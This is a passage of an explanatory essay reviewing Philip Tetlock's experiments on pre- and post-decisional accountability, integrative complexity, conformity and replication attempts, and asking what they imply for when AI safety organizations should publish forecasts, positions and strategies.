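# Accountability before and after a decision, and when AI safety organizations should announce their views

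## Accountability before and after a decision, and what AI safety organizations announce

Psychologists of judgment use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one will have to justify one's views or actions to someone else. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied since the early 1980s how that expectation changes people's thinking. One of his main claims is that people who expect to justify a view they have not yet formed tend to look for its weak points, while people who must justify a view they have already declared tend to defend it.

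AI safety organizations include the safety teams of AI laboratories, groups that test models for dangerous abilities, research institutes, funders and campaign groups. They announce many views about what should happen, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do, and they must decide when to announce them. Tetlock's experiments tested individuals on topics other than AI safety, so any lesson for these organizations is an inference from his work.

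### Who answers to whom, for what, and under what rules

Tetlock, interviewed by Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, defined accountability by four questions: who must answer, to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's chapter about intelligence agencies, adds the consequences of passing or failing. The answers vary so much that "more accountability" is not a very specific proposal. A tester who explains an odd result to a colleague and a campaign group director who defends a bill before a hostile committee are both accountable, but their audiences have different powers to question them, and they stand to lose different things.

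Political scientists study accountability as a relationship. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes an actor who must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens (2005), the actor can be a person or an agency, and the forum can be as broad as the general public. Psychologists mostly study what Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, call felt accountability, meaning a person's own perception that someone may evaluate her and demand an explanation, even if no one ever does. Tetlock's theory is about felt accountability, which can differ from formal oversight. People at an institute with no formal overseer may dread the comments under every post, while people at a closely regulated company may never think about the regulator.

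The ground rules of accountability include when people learn that they will have to explain their views. Suppose a head teacher must choose between two mathematics textbooks. If she learns while she is still undecided that she will have to explain her choice to a meeting of parents, she is under pre-decisional accountability. If she hears of the meeting only after ordering the books and telling her staff, she is under post-decisional accountability, because she is already committed to her view. Commitment here means having taken a stand that others know of or will see.

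Hall and colleagues distinguish accountability before and after a decision by when a person learns that she will have to answer for it. This distinction is of little use for an organization that publishes regularly, because its staff always know that readers will question them. But they can differ in whether they do their hard thinking before or after they take a position. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that varied this order. Every participant who would have to justify an opinion knew so from the start, but some wrote down their thoughts before stating the opinion and others afterwards.

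An audience can also judge either how someone reached a decision (process accountability) or how the decision or forecast turned out (outcome accountability). A driving examiner applies process accountability when watching a learner's mirrors, signals and speed, while a passenger with a train to catch applies outcome accountability when judging a taxi driver by whether the taxi reaches the station in time.

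Tetlock and Mellers present arguments for both process and outcome accountability. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so judging analysts by results can punish sound work. It can also lead them to play safe by following the consensus, or to insist that a failed forecast was right but early. People also manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth. On the other hand, following rules about process can become a ritual, and analysts can waste effort on looking rigorous. A record of who was right also protects dissenters whose colleagues have dismissed them as sloppy.

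An organization can combine the two, and process accountability can be tighter or looser. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) places assembly-line instructions at the tight end of a scale. The loose end is an open request, common in laboratory studies, to justify yourself to someone whose preferences you don't know.

### Tetlock's social contingency model

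Tetlock published his theory in a 1985 chapter called *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. Psychologists of judgment had mostly studied people working on problems alone. Tetlock proposed studying them as if they were politicians with constituents to satisfy. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, he assumed that everyone in social life has to account for their conduct, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He added a view then common in psychology, that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer to make up their minds quickly and with little effort.

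Together these assumptions suggest that a person who expects questions will look for the easiest way to keep her questioners' respect. Which way is easiest depends on whether she knows what they think and whether she has already committed herself.

A person who knows her audience's views and is free to choose can adopt them without weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. He told Beck that people sometimes drift without noticing towards what they take to be the social centre of gravity. Others shift on purpose and return to their earlier views once the audience has gone.

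If she does not know their views, she cannot copy them. Her best preparation is preemptive self-criticism, which means looking for objections to her own view before others raise them. On Tetlock's account, people make this effort because no easier course will protect them. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that she can instead move to the middle of the scale, where nobody will disagree with her very sharply, without doing any extra thinking. A moderate answer is therefore weak evidence of careful thought.

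Once someone has taken a stand, moving towards her questioner's view or airing new doubts makes her look as if she lacks the courage of her convictions. Most of her thinking then goes into defensive bolstering, the search for reasons why her stand is right. Tetlock and colleagues expected two motives to drive bolstering, a private wish to be consistent and a public wish to appear so. They predicted more bolstering from someone who must defend her opinion, because she has both motives, than from someone who keeps it to herself and has only the private one.

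The three responses can mix. A speaker may guess where an unknown audience stands, shift towards that guess, still work through the objections, and end up with a complicated middle position. The labels alone also don't show who is behaving well. Tetlock told Beck that in politics people can describe the same bolstering as rigid or principled, and the same self-criticism as thoughtful or flip-flopping. An institute is right to stand by a sound conclusion under bad criticism, but it is worrying if it would defend an unsound one just as hard.

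Applied to AI safety, the model suggests where reasoning may go wrong. A researcher who drafts a policy paper for a funder with well-known opinions can adopt those opinions. One who expects questions from engineers, officials and sceptical academics, and cannot predict their reactions, has a reason to test her argument first. A colleague who put the same argument in a press release last month has a reason to defend it. Even if all three are equally able and honest, their situations would pull their thinking in different directions. How far the experiments support this, and whether groups behave as individuals do, are empirical questions.

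### Complex thinking is not the same as updating

Self-criticism happens in private, so researchers look for signs of it in what people write. Tetlock usually measures integrative complexity, which trained coders score from 1 to 7. The score reflects differentiation, the number of distinct perspectives the writer considers, and integration, the connections the writer draws between them.

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with short texts on capital punishment. A writer who condemns it as barbaric and cannot see why anyone disagrees scores 1. A writer torn between horror at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scores 3, for raising two considerations without connecting them. A writer scores 5 by tracing the disagreement to the differing viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt.

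Updating means changing a belief, and what one does about it, in response to new evidence. The complexity score doesn't measure this, because it describes one text at one moment. It also ignores which position the writer takes, since one can argue for almost any position in a simple or complex way. Someone could write an essay that scores a 5, read a study that refutes its main premise, and keep the same opinion. The sentence "the test failed, so I withdraw the claim" would score low, even though it is a clear update. Tetlock told Beck that words such as "however" and "although" are a mark of complexity in presidential speeches, but an organization can add many of them to a report without changing any of its plans.

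Considering several perspectives may well make updating easier, because a person who has already thought about how she could be wrong will recognize evidence that she is. This link is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

Forecasting makes updating easier to see because each revision has a number and a date. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and they could revise their answers until each question resolved.

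### Predictions, positions and strategies

A prediction is a public claim about what will happen. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems outdo the best human programmers in early 2027. Outsiders can later score a prediction against what happened, which is easiest when its author names an event, a deadline and a probability, as in the missile question.

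Tetlock and Mellers list several difficulties with scoring forecasts. Deadlines are partly arbitrary. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the shorter period but still closer to the truth than most of his colleagues. A sound warning can also look mistaken because officials acted on it and prevented the harm. Their example, which people still dispute, is the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. This problem is acute for AI safety organizations, because many of their forecasts are warnings they hope someone will act on.

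A position is a public claim about what should be done. For example, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. There is no set date on which such a claim proves right or wrong. Critics can still examine the reasons for it and how they were reached, which is process accountability, and test the predictions behind those reasons. Each person who signs the letter also makes a public commitment of their own.

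An organization that announces a strategy makes a public claim about what it will do. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI, which means making systems far more capable than people act as people intend. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. A strategy binds an organization in a way that a forecast does not, because staff choose jobs based on it, partners and donors plan around it, and outsiders can compare the organization's conduct with its promise. Changing a strategy, unlike revising a forecast, can therefore let down people who relied on it, even when the change is a sensible response to evidence.

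Conditional commitments are one way to try to reconcile the two. A conditional commitment is a published promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. For example, a laboratory might promise to withhold a model if a named test finds that the model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The laboratory decides in advance which evidence will change its conduct, so it can act on that evidence without breaking its promise.

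Many documents combine a prediction, a recommendation and a commitment. A call for a pause, for example, usually rests on a prediction about what will happen without one, and its authors often go on to say what they will do next. It helps to separate these parts because different evidence should overturn each one, and different people are qualified to criticize each one.

An organization usually commits itself to a view before publishing it. A director who has described the draft to a major donor, or hired people to carry it out, has already taken a stand that others know of. If Tetlock's model holds for organizations, an objection raised before that point is more likely to change the conclusion than the same objection a month later. Delay also has risks, since a consultation can close or a legislature can vote while an institute is still revising its argument. An organization therefore needs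 to know what it should settle, and who should challenge its view, before it goes public.

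## What Tetlock's experiments on timing found

The experiment Tetlock published in 1989 with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger most closely resembles, among his early experiments, the choice between thinking first and announcing first. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups of about forty. The groups differed in whom participants expected to face and in whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after stating an opinion.

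### Four audiences and two orders of work

The researchers asked all participants about the same four policies: affirmative action quotas in universities and jobs, tuition at the University of California (which then charged students for services such as sports facilities but not for teaching), a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment for especially brutal crimes. They defined each policy but gave no evidence about it, so participants had to rely on arguments they already knew.

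Some participants expected no audience. The experimenter promised them that nobody could trace their answers, that researchers at another institution would analyse the material, and that they would sign with a five-digit number they chose themselves. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner. Others learned that the partner had expressed consistently liberal views at an earlier session, favouring affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposing capital punishment and tuition. The rest expected a partner who was conservative on all four issues.

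About half of the people in each audience condition had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings on the issues, and then rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The rest gave their ratings first and listed their thoughts afterwards. The experimenter told people who expected a conversation that their partner would receive their ratings and that the discussion would focus on those ratings. They also had to sign their names. For them, filling in the scales was a commitment in the sense used above, because another person would see the stand they had taken. The commitment was mild, though, since it took only a moment and nobody's job or reputation depended on it.

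People who expected a conversation received the same promise as everyone else that their lists of thoughts would be confidential, so they had no obvious reason to write them for the partner's benefit. Otherwise, someone who wanted to seem reasonable might have added a few polite concessions, which a coder could mistake for self-criticism. If participants believed the promise, the lists are better evidence of how they were thinking than a letter to the partner would have been.

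### How complex the thoughts were

Two coders scored each list for integrative complexity, and one of them knew neither the hypotheses nor which group a list came from. Their scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87), and where they differed the researchers used the blinded coder's score.

In the earlier examples about capital punishment, the flat condemnation scored 1, the torn writer scored 3, and the writer who set conditions for the penalty scored 5. Even numbers are for texts that fall between two levels. To score 7, a text must show awareness of complicated trade-offs between values or complicated relations between worldviews, and no participant earned that score.

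The table gives the average complexity score for each group, along with the average opinion, where a higher number means a more liberal view.

| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, opinion stated first | Liberalism of opinion, thoughts listed first | Liberalism of opinion, opinion stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
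| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who listed their thoughts first, those who expected a partner with unknown views wrote the most complex lists. Their average of 2.05 was reliably higher than the averages of the other three groups. It was about half a point above the anonymous group's average, or roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation, based on the test statistic that Tetlock and colleagues report. That is a large effect by the usual conventions. The pattern was statistically significant on three of the four issues, and weaker but in the same direction on tuition.

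Among people who stated their opinions first, expecting a conversation had the opposite effect. The anonymous participants averaged 1.64, while those expecting an unknown partner averaged 1.39 and those expecting a liberal averaged 1.32. The experiment's central finding is that expecting to talk with an unknown partner went with more complex thinking in people who had not yet taken a stand and simpler thinking in people who had.

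The evidence is weaker for the drop among people who expected a conservative partner, from 1.64 to 1.47. Tetlock and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic (F = 2.70) corresponds to about 0.10 on a two-sided test. They predicted the direction in advance, which is a reason to use a one-sided test, but this comparison adds little evidence on its own.

Committing to an opinion anonymously did not simplify people's thinking, although Tetlock's model had predicted that the private wish to be consistent would be enough. Anonymous participants who stated their opinions first scored 1.64, and those who listed their thoughts first scored 1.56, a difference that was not significant. Thinking became simpler only when people had taken a stand and also expected to defend it.

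Writing down an anonymous opinion may have tilted what people thought of next without making the structure of their thinking any simpler. Anonymous participants who had already given their opinions listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who had not. Most participants were liberal, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if they were defending their own views. Tetlock and colleagues do not report a separate test of the difference among anonymous participants, only that people who stated opinions first listed more liberal thoughts across all four audience conditions (2.16 against 1.72).

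Every average in the table is low for a scale that runs to 7. The highest, 2.05, is about halfway between the score for seeing only one side of capital punishment and the score for raising two considerations without connecting them. Accountability to a stranger made people more likely to mention something on the other side, but it did not lead them to a subtle analysis in five minutes.

The low scores also limit how much deterioration in thinking the scale could detect. Scores are whole numbers and cannot fall below 1, so an average of 1.32 means that at least 68 percent of the lists in that group scored exactly 1. Most of these participants were already as one-sided as the scale can record, so their scores could not have fallen if they had become more defensive.

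The researchers also used a balance index, which divides the number of thoughts on a person's dominant side by the total number of thoughts. Someone with four thoughts against capital punishment and one in favour scores 0.8, and a completely one-sided list scores 1. The index correlated strongly with complexity, but it gives weaker support to the claim about defensiveness. Among people who had stated their opinions first, only those expecting a liberal partner were significantly more one-sided than the anonymous group (0.92 against 0.86). Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a conservative were as balanced as those expecting a partner with unknown views (0.74 and 0.75), while the other two groups scored 0.82. For these mostly liberal participants, expecting a partner who was sure to disagree brought opposing thoughts to mind about as well as expecting one with unknown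 views, although it did not raise complexity as much.

People's thoughts also matched their ratings more closely when they gave the ratings first, which is further evidence of bolstering. The number of liberal thoughts correlated with liberal opinions at 0.60 among those who listed their thoughts first and at 0.74 among those who gave ratings first, a reliable difference. The figures for conservative thoughts were similar.

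Tetlock and colleagues offer two explanations for why commitment and an expected conversation together produced simpler thinking. Expecting to meet someone may make people more self-aware, so that contradictions in their own thinking bother them more. Or they may be preparing for the discussion by collecting points that make their position look sound. Tetlock and colleagues treat the explanations as compatible, and the data cannot separate them. The difference would matter in practice, because someone who is only preparing a case may still be able to list its weaknesses when a colleague asks in private, while someone who has stopped noticing contradictions may not.

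People who expected a conversation were more nervous than anonymous participants (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uncomfortable, but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun. These reactions were similar whether or not people had already taken a stand, and whatever they knew about the partner, so a team can't infer from feeling pressure alone that scrutiny is making it more self-critical.

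### Opinions moved towards a known listener

The last two columns of the table show conformity to a known audience. People who listed their thoughts first and expected no audience had an average opinion of 4.80. Those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. Both differences were statistically reliable. People expecting a stranger averaged 4.68, close to the anonymous group. This suggests that as a group they did not move to the middle of the scale, although individuals could have moved inwards from both ends without changing the average much.

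People who stated their opinions before writing about the issues did not reliably shift them towards anyone else's. Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this, because if conformity is a low-effort shortcut, it should have appeared whether or not people had time to think. It appeared only in people who had first spent five minutes writing about the issues.

The researchers concluded that much of the shift in opinions came from thinking about the partner. A person preparing to talk to a conservative imagines how a conservative sees capital punishment, and some of those considerations then affect her own view. Consistent with this, people expecting a liberal listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, against 0.78 in the anonymous group and 0.93 among those expecting a conservative. Adjusting statistically for the listed thoughts reduced the effect of a known audience on opinions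 but did not eliminate it.

They describe this as an effort to understand the listener's perspective and take it into account. The result also fits a less flattering explanation. Someone who had already decided to please her partner could have spent the five minutes finding reasons for the opinion she was about to give, and her list of thoughts would look much the same. Adjusting for the thoughts cannot show whether they came before the wish to agree.

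On either reading, when people knew what their listener believed, those who had time to think were the ones who conformed. If organizations behave the same way, an institute that spends two extra months on a paper for a funder whose opinions it knows may end up closer to the funder's views, with better arguments for having moved. The 1989 experiment therefore supports thinking before committing mainly when people cannot predict what their audience wants to hear.

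The participants' politics complicate some comparisons. They listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which automatically raised the complexity score. People who gave conservative opinions to a liberal partner were more self-critical than people who gave liberal opinions to a conservative partner. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the liberal surroundings rather than to any difference in how liberals and conservatives think. That seems sensible, because people in a local minority get more practice at anticipating objections. Many AI safety organizations also employ people who broadly agree with one another, so the result is at least a reason to ask whether employees who hold the majority view are less self-critical than those who dissent.

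Personality explained little. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler lists overall, but they were no more defensive after commitment. Socially anxious people seemed to react more strongly to accountability, with more self-criticism before taking a stand when accountable to a stranger and more bolstering after taking one when accountable to a conservative. These results come from a few groups of about forty people, and most of the personality predictions failed, so they justify further research but not choosing staff by personality.

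### Earlier experiments on first impressions and predictions

The 1989 study of four audiences built on two experiments that Tetlock published in 1983. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, participants expected to justify their views either to someone with known liberal or conservative opinions or to someone whose opinions they did not know. According to Psych Safety, people with a known audience shifted towards its views and thought no more complexly than usual, while people with an unknown audience kept their positions and thought in more complex ways. The 1989 study found the same contrast and also examined what happens once people have taken a stand.

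The 1983 results also suggested that people who resist shifting towards a known audience think in more complex ways than those who shift. In 1989, participants with a liberal partner wrote more complex lists when they gave more conservative opinions, but there was no such difference with a conservative partner. Disagreeing with one's audience may encourage thought in some circumstances, but the two experiments don't establish this as a general rule.

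The other experiment of 1983, *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, concerned a murder trial. People who judge a sequence of evidence often give too much weight to what they see first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Tetlock found this effect in participants who did not expect to justify their verdicts. Participants who did expect to justify them remembered more of the evidence and were not swayed by its order. According to Psych Safety's summary, accountability helped only when people knew about it before seeing the evidence.

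Tetlock ran a similar comparison with predictions in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), written with Jae Il Kim. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test, then predicted the same people's answers to another 16. One group believed its responses were anonymous. Another learned before seeing any answers that it would have to justify its responses. The third group learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers.

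People who knew from the start formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and had more appropriate confidence in their predictions than either the anonymous group or the group that received late notice. Confidence is appropriate, or well calibrated, when it matches performance. A forecaster who says she is 90 percent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident. She would have been well calibrated if she had said 60 percent. Tetlock and Mellers later cited this experiment as one demonstration that accountability can improve the calibration of probability estimates.

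The 1987 experiment matters because its questions had right answers. An opinion on capital punishment can't be marked correct, so a more complex list of thoughts about it is only presumed to be better. In the 1987 experiment, people predicted how test-takers had answered the other 16 questions, and those who thought about the test-takers more complexly predicted more accurately. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, report that the increase in complexity statistically accounted for the gains in accuracy and calibration. They also report that the same careful attention can make judgement worse when some of the information is irrelevant.

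Accountability reduced overconfidence in Tetlock's work with Kim, whereas raising the importance of a task has been known to increase it, as Tetlock and colleagues note. Tetlock's 1985 study of how people explain the behaviour of others found a related contrast. Observers tend to read an essay as a sign of what its writer believes and to overlook the pressures on the writer. This tendency weakened when people expected to justify their interpretation, and strengthened when they expected only to pass information on to someone who knew nothing about the subject. Telling staff that a forecast is important, or that the public will read it, does not by itself lead them to expect that someone will question their reasons.

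### Two manipulations under one label

Psychologists often combine two different manipulations when they summarize all these results as showing that accountability works before a decision and fails after it. In the murder trial and the personality test, Tetlock varied whether people learned that they would have to justify themselves before or after they saw the evidence. In the study of policy opinions, every accountable participant knew about the conversation in advance, and the researchers varied whether people had taken a stand before they wrote down their thoughts.

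Late notice and prior commitment had different effects. In the personality experiment, people who received late notice had seen the evidence but had not committed themselves to a view in front of anyone. They missed the improvement that early notice produced. In the 1989 experiment, people who had already stated an opinion to a stranger or a liberal partner who would question them later wrote somewhat simpler lists than people with no audience.

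The likely reasons differ too. Someone who doesn't expect questions may skim the evidence and settle on an early impression, and a later warning cannot bring back details she never noticed. The better recall in the murder trial fits this explanation. Someone who has taken a stand may know the opposing arguments but have a reason to leave them off her list. This would also explain why accountability could still help people in the 1989 experiment even though they had probably heard arguments about capital punishment for years. They could recall those arguments when needed, while participants in the personality test may have been unable to recall answers they had barely noticed. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

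This distinction matters in AI safety work. Suppose an evaluation team reads hundreds of transcripts to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and learns only afterwards that outside specialists will question its interpretation. The team resembles the people in the personality test who received late notice. It would need to hear about the specialists before it starts reading, because the harm comes from what the readers failed to look for. Now suppose the team knew about the specialists from the start, but its director told a journalist that the model was dangerous before anyone had written the analysis. This is closer to the 1989 experiment, and earlier notice would not help because everyone already had it. The director would have to wait until the analysis was written before saying what it showed.

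Neither experiment matches the case of the head teacher who hears of the parents' meeting only after ordering the textbooks, since she has both committed herself and received late notice. The experiments don't show whether these two disadvantages add up, though she might be at least as defensive as the participants who had stated their opinions. Organizations that publish regularly are rarely in her position, so the 1989 experiment, which varied the order of thinking and commitment, is more relevant to them.

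Tetlock has not always used the term "predecisional accountability" in the same way. In their paper on the dilution effect, he and Boettger use it for cases where people learn, before they see the relevant evidence, that they are accountable to an audience whose opinions they don't know. In a 2017 interview with Beck, he used "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" for cases where people respect the audience, don't know its views, and don't feel pressure to justify what they have previously said or done. The earlier description concerns when people learn that they are accountable, whereas the later one includes the absence of past commitments.

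The 2017 description also adds respect for the audience, which the researchers did not vary in the 1989 experiment, where the audience was just another participant. People plausibly prepare less carefully for an audience they regard as foolish or hostile, but these experiments don't provide evidence for that. Tetlock told Beck that only specialized and carefully designed forms of accountability made people more self-critical and more resistant to bias, and that most forms do not improve judgement.

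### What the researchers measured

The experiments measured different things and support different conclusions. The 1989 experiment measured the opinions people gave and how complex and balanced their listed thoughts were. The murder-trial study measured judgements of a case and memory for the evidence. Tetlock and Kim measured impressions, confidence and the accuracy of predictions, and only their study supports the claim that early accountability made people right more often.

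None of Tetlock's timing experiments measured whether people revise a public stand when new evidence arrives. In the 1989 experiment, participants rated each policy once. They were not asked to rate it again after seeing new evidence, such as a study on deterrence or a case of wrongful execution. Committed participants wrote simpler thoughts, but this does not establish that they would have rejected contrary evidence. Someone who spends five minutes assembling arguments for capital punishment may still change her mind when she learns that the main one rests on a mistake.

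The murder trial experiment comes closest to testing updating. Participants who expected to have to justify themselves adjusted their early impressions more readily as contradictory evidence appeared. But they had not told anyone that the defendant was guilty before they saw the defence evidence, so they could change their minds without embarrassment or letting anyone down.

Tetlock's timing experiments support the inference that, under the right conditions, people examine a view more critically before they have committed to it. Whether an announced view is also harder to correct is a separate question, the one that matters most to an organization, and testing it would take another design. Researchers could ask some people to announce a view to an audience and others to keep the question open, then give both groups the same strong evidence against the view and compare who changed their minds,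 by how much and how soon. They would also need a condition with weak or misleading evidence, because someone who abandons a sound position at the first objection has not updated well either.

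## How well the finding holds up and whether it applies to organizations

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but psychologists have run hundreds of others on accountability. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 of them, published in 211 articles between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that such findings don't always translate directly to public administration, the field they were writing for.

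According to Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, the most common effect was that people who expect to answer for a decision take longer over it. Extra time usually goes with extra effort, but people can also spend it finding better reasons for a first impression, so it is weak evidence of better judgement. Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow setting. In the 2019 review, 83 percent of the studies were laboratory studies and 73 percent used students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

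The total of 266 is a poor guide to how well researchers have tested each half of Tetlock's claim. According to Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, an influential 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock highlighted the promise of pre-decisional accountability to an audience with unknown views. Researchers who wanted to reduce a particular bias then tried that form on negotiators, on auditors and salespeople who distort evidence to suit an early preference, and on people whose feelings about a manager affect their view of the project he proposes. Sluga thinks most of these studies show that accountability could be used to improve performance.

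Few of these researchers had reason to study people defending a view they had already declared. As a result, many studies have tested whether early accountability helps, but far fewer have tested whether defending a declared view narrows people's thinking. There does not seem to be a preregistered repeat of the 1989 experiment (one whose researchers fix their analysis before collecting data), or a meta-analysis of studies comparing thinking first with announcing first.

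### Regulators and judges

Schillemans, who studies public governance at Utrecht University, adapted Tetlock's murder trial experiment for people whose jobs involve weighing evidence. In his version, a semi-public organization had gone bankrupt and its chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read eighteen pieces of evidence, nine suggesting guilt and nine suggesting innocence. They had limited time and could not take notes or look back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating with every relevant fact they could remember.

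Among 86 students and 77 professional regulators, accountability made no difference, probably because participants hardly noticed it. Schillemans had told them that someone would assess their judgement, but he mentioned it among other information, and he learned in the debriefings that some people had missed or disregarded it. He made accountability much more vivid for a new group of 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain their judgement face to face to colleagues and professors in the workshop that followed.

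In this group, people who expected to explain themselves recalled more facts correctly and made fewer mistakes. If the accountable and unaccountable groups were about equal in size, Schillemans's test statistics correspond to differences of roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, which are moderate effects. But accountable participants were no more likely to connect and weigh the evidence in their written justifications, rather than list it in bullet points. This was the closest measure Schillemans had to integrative complexity.

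Schillemans also writes in his summary that accountability guarded against bias from the order of the evidence. That claim has less support than his others, because the results he reports for the legal professionals cover only recall, mistakes and reasoning style. The bias was clear among the students and regulators, who judged the executive more harshly when they read the incriminating evidence last. Tetlock had found that the earliest evidence counted most, but he made participants think for two minutes before recalling the evidence, and Schillemans had no time for a pause.

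Expertise helped with some errors. Students made twice as many mistakes as regulators, and almost half of the regulators made none, compared with 8 percent of the students. Yet the order of the evidence swayed the regulators at least as much as it did the students. An experienced team testing an AI model might report every result correctly and still give too much weight to the transcript it read last.

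If an institute mentions outside review only in its staff handbook, its researchers may be as unaware of it as the regulators were in Schillemans's failed attempt to make them feel accountable. The experiment did not test the other half of Tetlock's claim, because no participant had to defend a judgement they had already declared.

### Attempts to repeat related results

Experimenters in Berlin and Basel tested whether explaining one's reasoning improves judgement when people get quick feedback. Participants learned to estimate how toxic bugs in drawings were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates in training and saw the correct answer after each one. Some also had to explain twenty of their estimates, without knowing in advance which ones, well enough for another person to reach the same figure.

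Explaining made no difference to accuracy in either city. In Berlin, with 144 participants, the four features combined by multiplication, a kind of task people usually handle by remembering similar cases. In Basel, with 110, the features added up, so weighing them carefully should have helped. Even there, the results of the final test were about eleven times more probable if explaining had no effect than if it helped. Explaining also did not change the strategies people used. Participants were slightly less confident immediately after explaining an estimate. Those who wrote better explanations were no more accurate.

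People who see the right answer 250 times may gain little from expecting to be questioned. This limits how far the result applies to AI safety, where someone who forecasts a catastrophe or recommends a law may wait years for feedback, if any comes. The result is still evidence against the idea that having to explain a judgement generally improves it.

The Basel result also suggests another way to read some of the favourable evidence. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged better under process accountability than under outcome accountability, but only in tasks that rewarded weighing and adding up clues. We can't tell from this comparison whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability did harm. Harm from outcome accountability is a plausible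 explanation, since in Basel explaining brought no gain over having no accountability.

Other researchers have failed to repeat specific results. In 2009 Ferdinand Vieider reported that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, found no such effect in three experiments. The last closely followed Vieider's materials and procedure with almost twice as many participants, and the data favoured the conclusion that accountability made no difference.

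One failed replication bears more directly on organizations because it concerns escalating commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a course of action that is going badly. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people escalated less when they had to answer for how they decided, and more when they had to answer for the results. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to repeat this in 2021, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed. They first kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to the original and found no effect. They then made the accountability stronger and enlarged the sample, and again found no effect.

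The evidence for escalation itself has held up somewhat better. In 1976 Staw found that people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves than when they had inherited it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for his result from a preregistered replication. People probably do cling to their own choices to some degree, but the evidence on how accountability changes that is much weaker than it was in the 1990s.

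None of these failures directly contradicts the 1989 experiment, but they are a reason to expect smaller effects if someone repeats it. A study with about forty people per group is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so studies of that size that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. The true benefit of expecting an unknown partner, about 0.9 standard deviations in the original, could be half as large even if no one made a mistake. The drop in complexity after people had stated an opinion was smaller, so a similar shrinkage would make it hard to detect.

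### When careful attention makes judgement worse

If you knew only that a student studies thirty hours a week, you would probably predict high grades. Learning that she has two brothers and prefers tea to coffee shouldn't change your prediction. Many people instead move it towards the average, giving the useful fact less weight. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether accountability reduces the tendency of irrelevant facts to make predictions less extreme. They asked 160 people to predict students' grades, giving some only useful facts and others the same facts mixed with irrelevant ones, and measured how far the predictions strayed from a middling grade. When people had only useful facts, accountability hardly mattered. The average was 0.62 for those who expected to justify their predictions and 0.58 for the others. Irrelevant facts reduced the average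 to 0.32 among people who were not accountable and to 0.11 among those who were, who could barely tell strong students from weak ones.

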